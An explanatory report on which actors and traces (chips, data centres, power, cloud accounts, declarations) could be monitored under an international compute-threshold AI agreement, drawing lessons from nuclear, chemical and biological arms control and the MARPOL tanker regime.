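# The compliance surface of an international AI agreement: which actors and points can be monitored and enforced

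## What a compliance point is

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments between states about how they and the companies on their territory build or use AI systems. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, most of them out of concern that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Such an agreement could require anyone planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP to notify an authority first. A training run is the computation that turns a large amount of data into a working model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computation a run uses.

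In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines nearly the same rule as a bargain between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation, and an undeclared run above that amount would be a breach. Neither side would have to stop developing AI, and each would get advance notice of the other's large runs.

A company that ignores the rule and trains a model in secret still leaves traces. It needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which someone has to order, and a building with heavy cooling and a power connection to house them. If it rents the chips, it has an account with a cloud provider, a firm that sells computing over the internet and keeps billing records. The machines produce logs, and the staff know what they are working on. The company will probably also want to release the finished model. *Verification methods for international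 AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) matches most of these traces with a way to detect them: satellite and infrared images for the building, grid data for the power, customs and bank records for the chips, whistleblowers for the staff, and inspections for what remains.

Each of these is a compliance point, meaning an actor, object or event that someone can check to see whether a party is keeping an obligation. A regime's compliance surface is the set of all its compliance points.

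The size of that surface depends heavily on how the obligation is worded. A promise to develop AI with good intentions has almost none, because nobody can observe an intention. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) leaves such promises out of its analysis for that reason. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats turning a broad goal into a concrete, checkable claim as a separate task. The notice rule is concrete, but showing a breach requires establishing both that a run went over the limit and that no notice came before it.

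### How large the traces are

The size of a run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × time

A chip's peak is the fastest it can work. A run gets only a share of that peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip now used as a common unit (the "H100-equivalent"), has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak, one such chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a run of 10^26 operations in that time would need about 29,000 chips.

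*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, so the run in the example would draw about 29 megawatts. A company could also use a different number of chips, and the same run would take about 290 days with 10,000 or 29 days with 100,000.

An outside observer may learn how many chips a site has and of what type, but will rarely know what share of peak performance they achieve. The observer can still use the formula by assuming the chips run at 100% of peak. Even then, a site with fewer than about 11,600 such chips cannot reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A chip count can therefore rule out a training run of that size at a small site, but it cannot establish that a large site did one, since 29,000 chips might have spent the whole period answering customers' questions.

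The number of chips needed for a prohibited run depends on the threshold. Of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set thresholds, prohibiting runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run at the lowest limit would need 290 chips and a run at the highest would need 290,000. The strictest draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It also calls for monitoring runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards and clusters as small as 16 H100s, which would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. Thresholds also become less effective as better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation.

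### Verification and enforcement

Verification is gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations. Enforcement is what anyone does to stop, reverse or penalise a breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as ways to give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. The word "confidence" is apt because no arms treaty has ever offered certainty about compliance.

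A state can collect some of that evidence alone, with satellites and intelligence services. Harack and colleagues call this unilateral verification, as opposed to cooperative verification, in which the state being checked helps demonstrate its own compliance. They think unilateral methods can show in broad terms what another state is doing, such as its investment in chips and power, but not what its chips compute.

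Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate verification from enforcement. They cite the precedent of nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Some mechanisms do both, such as a chip that runs at full speed only with a valid licence. This is convenient, but it gives whoever issues the licences a good deal of power, and Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of the mechanism. They also note that an agreement can define refusing a check as a violation.

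### The state, the company and the observer

An AI treaty involves three roles that are easy to confuse. A state signs the treaty and is accountable for it. A company carries out the regulated activity, in this case training. An observer examines the evidence, and may be another state, an international body, a domestic regulator or a private auditor. Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security, but their Prover can be either a government or a private institution, and that difference matters for a treaty. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which classifies the actors in about 1,000 AI governance documents, separates those who must comply from those who enforce and those who monitor.

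A treaty binds the states that join it, but not the companies that train models. A foreign inspector has no independent power to fine a company, search its offices or demand its records. The company's own government can do all of these once it has a law that allows it. A treaty duty on the state ("no run above the threshold on your territory without notice") therefore usually has to become a domestic duty on the company ("file a notice before you start"). In Daley's version, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to produce tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare the records it receives with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it could ask for managed access, which is an inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

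The exception is a training run by a military or another state body. The state is then both the signatory and the developer, so there is no independent company to file anything.

Splitting the duty in two means it can be broken in two ways: a company may deceive its government, or a government may ignore a breach. Observers abroad can find it impossible to tell which has happened. Baker and colleagues propose to distinguish the two with reporting duties. A host government or cloud provider should normally notice a breach on its own territory or machines before an international observer does, so a prompt report counts in its favour and failure to report counts against it. That seems reasonable when the breach was hard to miss, but less so when the government had as little evidence as everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's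 domestic enforcement. One answer is to examine the state's own system. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Staffell and Villalobos, with other co-authors, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify state jurisdictions rather than individual firms or projects.

### Declared and undeclared activity

Declared activity is what a party has reported and others can check. Others must find undeclared activity before they can check it.

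Suppose a developer gives notice of a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a named data centre. Baker and colleagues break the observer's job into four parts. The observer must check whether the developer did what the notice describes, whether the run meets the rules that apply to it, whether the same data centre also did something unreported, and whether the developer or anyone else in the country has another, unreported data centre. A sensible cheat picks the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Flawless checks on the named site achieve little if a second site is easy to hide. However, Baker and colleagues note that a cheat could also combine small violations of several kinds into a large one.

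The undeclared part could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, about 35 times what the 100-day run needs. This is an upper limit on the number of chips in hidden clusters, since chips without a known owner may be spread around the world in small lots.

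It also describes a world without required declarations. An agreement would normally begin with declarations of existing chips, which would reduce the number of chips unaccounted for. A state that left a site off its list would be in breach from the first day, before it had trained any models there.

### Seven tests

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for verifying AI through computing power: frontier training requires it, observers can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, anyone can measure it, and few companies have much of it. These are good reasons, but they suit hardware. Comparing a chip factory with a whistleblower or a published model also requires asking about harm, timing and secrecy, so this report uses seven tests.

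None of them has a fixed threshold for passing. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80% of a state's hardware. They say how worrying the other 20% is depends on why the parties wanted the agreement.

1. Is it visible? A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size, and satellites can usually pick it out. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, with air conditioning like that on any shop or office. A training algorithm can leave the building on a memory stick.

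2. Are there few actors? It is easier to watch ten firms than ten thousand, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The number often depends on where the parties set the threshold. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above a hundredth of that.

3. Is it close to the harm? Nobody fears arithmetic as such; the FLOP count stands in for what a model might be able to do. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* warns that rules built on "imperfect but easily measured proxies" can miss their purpose. Daley gives an example: a model that gets more computing time to reason about each question can gain abilities without any new training run.

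4. Can a developer bypass it? Wasil and colleagues list underground sites, waste heat pumped into a lake or the sea, shell companies and older chips. A developer might also rent capacity in a country outside the agreement, or spread one run over several firms so that no single part crosses the threshold. In that last case every site may be in plain view, and the difficulty is adding them up.

5. Does it give warning in time? Chip orders come before a run, while a released model comes after it. Daley says that a regime which finds a prohibited run only once the model exists and someone has copied it "provides information, not a warning". Quarterly reports would usually miss the start and the end of a 29-day run on 100,000 chips.

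6. What secrets does checking expose? To confirm that a run stayed under the threshold, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. These could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work, so that openness about compliance conflicts with secrecy about everything else. A list of who owns which chips gives away much less than a record of what the chips did.

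7. Who can act on a finding? An analyst who spots an unreported building in a satellite image can only pass the image on. A cloud provider can suspend an account the same afternoon, and a national regulator can order a shutdown on its own territory. A foreign government has protests, sanctions and export controls, which work more slowly and tend to cost both sides something.

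## What arms control treaties count and inspect

Inspectors cannot count what states mostly fear from each other's weapons, such as a surprise attack or a bomb that a rival finishes before anyone can respond. Negotiators have therefore tended to write treaties around something countable that is associated with the danger, such as kilograms of plutonium or missile silos. A compute threshold for AI is the same kind of proxy, using FLOP in place of dangerous abilities. Some older proxies have lasted for decades, but at least one was already failing when the parties signed the treaty.

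### Nuclear material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. In practice, every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has an unusually high share of the isotope uranium-235, and making either usually takes a large plant. A workshop that turns this material into a bomb can be small and look like any other, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts the material.

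The method is bookkeeping. A state reports what each facility holds and what enters and leaves it, and inspectors check the reports with measurements, seals and cameras. They then work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

An honest operator's result should be zero, but no instrument measures nuclear material perfectly. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms.

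To judge whether a gap of that size matters, the IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount of material at which one can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The unit is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium, so the 80 kilograms lost in measurement error would be ten significant quantities. These thresholds may be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* prints estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a highly skilled state needs only 3 kilograms of plutonium or 5 of highly enriched uranium for a 20-kiloton explosion, somewhat larger than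 the one at Hiroshima.

The IAEA also sets itself deadlines for detecting a diversion: one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The deadlines roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. Plutonium already in metal form could take little more than a week, so a check that meets the one-month deadline could still come too late.

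Bookkeeping covers only what a state has declared. During the 1980s, Iraq belonged to the NPT and received regular IAEA inspections while running a large undeclared enrichment programme, partly in buildings on a site that inspectors visited to check its declared reactors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) notes that American intelligence also missed the programme's extent. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers.

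The remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states may accept or decline. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit places outside the declared facilities, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal traces of enrichment. The protocol also affects what the IAEA is prepared to conclude. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements also had the protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material.

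When inspectors lose access, they can lose track of material they had already verified, as happened in Iran. IAEA inspectors were in Iran's nuclear facilities almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked several nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement on resuming inspections, reached in Cairo in September 2025, lasted ten weeks. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its governing board, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms on the day the attacks began. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the stock, but the agency can no longer say where any of it is.

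The IAEA had already lost some access in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and inspectors could no longer visit the workshops that make centrifuges. Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without giving its exact location. The agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried.

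Inspectors later resumed some checks at sites the strikes had not hit, but stopped again when the United States and Israel launched further attacks on 28 February 2026. Since then they have returned only to the Bushehr power station. In November 2026 the agency again reported that it could not rule out a diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The board had found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, but did not refer the case to the Security Council until September 2026. France, Germany, Britain and the United States called the delay "patience and prudence" in a statement that the UK government published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

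A register of AI chips would have the same weakness. Even a completely accurate register could lose most of its value if inspectors had no access for a few months, because the owner could move the chips.

### Missiles and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which were silos in the ground and tubes in submarines. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. Satellites could not count the warheads, the part of the weapon that destroys cities, because warheads are small and sit inside the missile.

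Counting launchers made sense as long as each launcher meant one warhead. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that carried three warheads, each with its own target, and the Soviet Union followed. Both could then add thousands of warheads without building new silos. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, tried to fix this by counting every missile of a given type as a multiple-warhead missile if that type had ever been flight-tested with several warheads. Test flights were visible from outside the country, so the other side could apply the rule without knowing what each deployed missile carried. This meant assuming the worst case, much as an observer can assume that a data centre's chips run at full speed.

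Counting warheads required inspections, which the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 introduced. Its successor, New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the hosts opened its nose but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design. By convention, each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

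The pandemic stopped these inspections in 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences recounts in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, expired in February 2026. Both governments can still count silos by satellite, but they again have to estimate how many warheads each missile carries.

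### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that a state holds for use as a weapon. The ban depends on the state's purpose, which inspectors can't observe directly, so the treaty also lists specific chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no civilian use, and a state may keep up to one tonne of them in total for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 covers ingredients with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which can be used in ink or to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

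The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes lighter duties for more ordinary chemicals. A state must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200. The rules also cover large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some could switch to making chemicals for weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. Chemical companies pressed the negotiators to limit these visits to protect their trade secrets.

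The system has worked well for declared stockpiles, all of which states had destroyed by 2023, about 72,000 tonnes in total. It has worked less well for chemicals missing from the lists and for states that lied. States added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, although the general ban had always covered them. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for further chemical attacks.

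For such cases, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may restrict what inspectors see but may not refuse them. No member has ever demanded one, even over Syria, probably in part because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand in return. If an AI agreement included a right to inspect any suspicious data centre, that right could also go unused.

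The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and no lists. Its negotiators had nothing suitable to count. A few cells can grow into a dangerous amount within days or weeks, so biology has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium, and the same tank can grow a vaccine or anthrax. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

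In 1995 the members began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations of certain laboratories, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not detect cheating and would expose secrets of its biological defence work and its drug industry. Supporters thought some deterrence was better than none, but the talks collapsed that year, and the members have not agreed on a replacement.

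### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear tests can be monitored by detecting the explosion. Fallout reveals a test in the air, and other instruments can detect tests at sea or in space. Underground tests were harder to identify in the 1960s because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. Daley recounts how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to a full ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The Soviet side also regarded inspectors as potential spies.

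The parties also disagreed about procedures and wording, so compromising on five might not have saved the ban. The treaty they signed that summer prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It ended most of the fallout, but both countries kept testing weapons underground for more than 25 years. An AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by covering large commercial data centres but not military ones.

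### When inspection reveals too much

In several of these disputes, one side wanted more access than the other thought safe. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Arming is expensive, and two rivals who agreed to hold back could keep the same balance at lower cost. A state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look everywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because the inspectors would also learn where to strike.

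They build a mathematical model with two states, one that may arm in secret and one that watches. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the watched state has no reason to cheat if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can lose when the deal collapses, G is how much better off it is with the new weapon than if it is caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the expected profit.

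With the invented values S = 5, G = 20, k = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the chance of detection must be at least 22%. If the state can arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2) and the other values stay the same, the required chance rises to 63%. A country with a large stock of chips would be like the faster-arming state, because it could start a forbidden training run without building anything.

If satellites and spies already detect enough cheating, the parties can make a deal without inspections. If not, inspections can raise τ, but they also give the watching state information it could use in a war. Above some level of access, the watching state would do better to attack or arm than to keep its word, and the watched state knows this. A deal is then possible only if the access needed to catch cheating is below that level. In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing useful in a war,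 however tempting the forbidden weapon is.

That last result depends on generous assumptions. In the model, each side knows what the other stands to gain, an innocent state never triggers an alarm, and a detected breach always ends the deal. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change the result much. The slow referral of Iran suggests that a formal response is less automatic than the model requires.

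Iraq is one of three episodes that test the argument. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programmes but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office, which concealed weapons work and also guarded Saddam Hussein's life. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have.

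Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in the open, where spies could see them. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because it had run down its stocks of war material and wanted to hide this, especially from France, which it had promised to defend.

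Most of the Cold War evidence comes from pairs of similar negotiations, one that failed and one that succeeded. A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, while the similar SALT talks succeeded once satellites had improved. Talks on medium-range missiles stalled in the early 1980s over an American demand for inspections at any time and in any place. The United States came to regret that demand when it considered having Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was of the banned type and recorded nothing about the design of the others. Some confidential methods of checking computation also aim to verify compliance without revealing other details.

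The documents show convincingly that governments worried about giving away secrets, but they are weaker evidence on how often this worry alone prevented a deal. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, and their figure that these arms races make up almost 40% of military spending over two centuries does not measure how much of that spending better inspections would have avoided. In the 1987 case, new leadership may have mattered as much as the new inspection rules, since Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book gives more weight to such changes, arguing that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible.

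Events in Iran fit the argument but do not prove it. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that military action followed IAEA findings twice within 18 months, and that Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for strikes. Iran also says that a US$20 million American reward for information could turn inspectors into spies. A government would keep inspectors out if it feared air strikes or if it was hiding uranium, so outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone which is true, as was also the case with Iraq.

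### Telling military from civilian use

Another explanation is based on the technology itself. Political scientists have tested it on 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms, from early firearms to drones. For each, they examined whether an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Checking a limit takes closer inspection when the two versions look alike, and inspectors see a great deal besides the weapon in question when the technology is widely used.

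Some technologies changed over the years, so the 24 technologies yield 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with close inspection. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, without verification. |

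Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The technology is also separate from most other military activity, so inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This may explain why so many states accept nuclear inspections.

Military and civilian uses of space technology became harder to tell apart over time. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could distinguish scientific satellites from orbiting weapons fairly well, and in 1967 they agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to destroy it, and both armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites for navigation and communication. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In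 one round, the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States could not work out how to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

The two accounts explain SALT differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while the comparison of technologies credits changes in the rockets. By about 1970, military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch sites. An American intelligence estimate from 1971 discusses these physical differences, which supports the second explanation. But the satellites improved and the rockets changed within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from SALT alone how much each contributed.

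Covering every technology guards against choosing only convenient cases, but the sample is small and uneven, with 16 of the 29 cases in one group. The researchers rated each technology as high or low themselves, and a different rating of a borderline technology could move it into another group. They also left out components, production methods and technologies that only support other weapons. The excluded components include microprocessors, so the researchers did not test limits on the hardware that most proposed AI agreements would count.

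### Data centres and ordinary software

A large data centre takes a long time to build, as a battleship does, and satellites can usually find it. On Coe and Vaynman's account, two rivals could therefore limit the number or size of such sites without inspections, provided that few could escape notice. Limiting what the chips inside compute would require access, and the risk of granting it would depend on what else was in the building. A site where a private company only trains models would be much easier to open to inspectors than one that also runs programs for the armed forces. An agreement that required large training runs to take place at sites separate from other work would therefore make inspection safer.

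The comparison of 24 technologies leads to a bleaker forecast for AI. The researchers expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with the differences hidden in their code. They also expect AI to spread so widely through armed forces and economies that any inspection would reveal too much. They therefore suggest rules on how states use AI, though they accept that a breach would become apparent only after the damage was done.

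This forecast is more persuasive for software than for data centres. A limit on military AI requires someone to tell military from civilian systems, but a threshold that applies to every large training run does not. Coe and Vaynman mention an older version of this approach, in which the interwar powers could have made limits on motorised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been absurdly disruptive. Requiring advance notice of large training runs would be far less so, and even a ban on them would leave existing models in use. An inspector would still have to tell a training run from ordinary work on the same chips, which is a difficult technical problem but a narrower one than judging what a model is for.

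Both explanations suggest that arms control would fail for ordinary software. A program is small and easy to copy, and anyone searching for a forbidden one would have to examine computers that hold almost everything else a state and its companies want to protect. Coe and Vaynman contrast cyber weapons with warships for much the same reason. States might still agree to ban a type of software, but probably without inspectors, as they did with biological weapons.

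## Where environmental and financial regimes place duties

Most arms treaties limit things that governments own. Agreements on pollution and money laundering have to change what private firms do, as an AI agreement would, and their negotiators could choose which firms to place duties on. A rule against discharging oil at sea can apply to a ship's captain or to the yard that built the ship. The treaty on oil pollution places duties on both, so the results can be compared.

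### Oil from tankers

An empty tanker needs ballast, usually seawater, to stay stable. Until the 1950s, crews filled some of the cargo tanks with seawater after each delivery, washed the others with more seawater, and pumped the oily mixture overboard before the next port. The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) explains that the practice dates from tankers that carried light refined oils, which evaporated quickly when spilled. But crude oil can float long distances and wash up on beaches. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that about 0.4% of a cargo clings to the tanks, or 400 tons on an average tanker. Together, tankers were dumping a million tons or more a year.

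The main treaty on the problem is MARPOL, which states adopted in 1973 through the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, and strengthened in 1978. It limits what a captain may pump out. Within 50 miles of a coast, the discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the ship may release up to 60 litres per mile. The total for a voyage in ballast may not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, this limit is less than 7 of the 400 tons left in the tanks, so full compliance would have ended nearly all of this pollution.

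MARPOL also specifies the equipment a tanker must have. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude-oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil from the cargo, and the residue goes ashore with the rest of the oil. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

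*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found that compliance with equipment rules for oil tankers was far higher than with limits on oil discharge, although both gave shipping companies strong financial reasons to cheat. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites Mitchell's figures. From 1954 to 1978, when the regime relied on discharge limits, tankers released three to thirty times the legal amount. Compliance with the equipment rules was "almost perfect". Because the first figure measures oil and the second counts ships, comparing them does not show how much oil pollution at sea fell.

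Catching an illegal discharge took luck, because a patrol aircraft or ship had to find the slick, link it to a particular tanker and, outside the coastal zone, show that the tanker had exceeded 60 litres per mile. The case then went to the courts of the flag state, the country where the owner had registered the ship. That country might have little reason to prosecute if its own beaches were clean and it earned a good deal from registrations. The limit for the whole voyage was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its washings. But the inspectors who could check the tanks worked in oil-exporting countries, which were usually far from the damage and had little reason to act against a customer.

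An owner who wanted a tanker without segregated ballast tanks had to get past many more people:

1. The shipyard had to agree to build it, knowing that the design broke the rules.
2. A classification society, a private body that surveys ships during construction and afterwards, had to approve it.
3. Insurers, who rely on those surveys, had to cover it.
4. The flag state, or a society acting for it, had to issue a certificate that the ship met MARPOL's oil rules.
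5. Officials in any port could then ask for the certificate, look at the ship and detain it.

Most of these checks took place before the ship had carried any oil. Inspectors also didn't need to catch the crew in the act, because they could still see at the next port that a required tank was missing. Mitchell also credits the low costs to governments, which could rely on existing surveys and inspections.

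Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker, equal to 250 days of detention, so avoiding one short detention would not have justified the expense. But an owner without the tanks risked detention in every port for as long as the ship was in service.

### Could oil prices or American power explain it?

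Oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s, which made the oil in the washings worth saving. This probably explains some of the enthusiasm for crude-oil washing. Barker and Allsop of BP Shipping say in *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures* that it became standard on very large tankers because it cut the time crews spent washing tanks with water. It also stopped sludge from building up. Some owners would therefore have installed it for commercial reasons, even without a treaty.

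Segregated ballast tanks are better evidence for Mitchell's claim. They brought the owner no economic benefit and added about $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, on top of the purchase price. Careful handling of the washings could save about $17,000 of oil per voyage. If prices had driven behaviour, owners would probably have skipped the tanks and saved the oil, but they did roughly the opposite. Part of the reason is that the saved oil often belonged to an oil company, while an independent shipowner had the trouble of saving it.

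State power is a more serious alternative explanation. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had far more influence over other countries. Most shipping states disliked the requirement for segregated tanks but accepted it, largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The United States put the equipment rules into its own law in 1978, and the US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) gave inspectors guidance on enforcing them. An owner who wanted to deliver oil to American ports would have needed the equipment even if MARPOL had failed.

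American power explains why the rule existed and probably some of the compliance, but not why compliance differed between the two kinds of rule, which applied to the same countries in the same years. The United States could detain a ship for lacking a tank, but it could not easily prove what a captain had done in the middle of the Atlantic.

Downs and colleagues raise a wider doubt about compliance figures, which is that a high rate may only mean the promise was easy. States choose which treaties to sign, and many treaties require little more than members would have done anyway. A more demanding promise needs a heavier penalty. They illustrate this with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. A deal to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each country answers cheating by suspending the deal for two periods, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more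 than about 37%. The tanker rules were expensive enough to be demanding, and Downs and colleagues think they worked because the threat of detention backed up the inspections. An AI agreement that only required notice of large training runs would need much less enforcement than one that banned them.

Compliance with the equipment rules did not end oil pollution. According to the OECD, illegal discharges from the routine operation of ships still exceeded eight *Exxon Valdez* spills a year decades after MARPOL. At about 37,000 tonnes a spill, that is roughly 300,000 tonnes of oil. Much of the remaining pollution comes from engine rooms, on ships of every kind. Ships carry a separator that removes oil from engine-room waste water, but some crews bypass it with a hose or pipe, known as a "magic pipe", which they remove before an inspection. The separator depends on the crew using it, unlike a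 segregated ballast tank, which is part of the hull. Some proposed controls on AI chips rely on software that an owner might similarly switch off or bypass.

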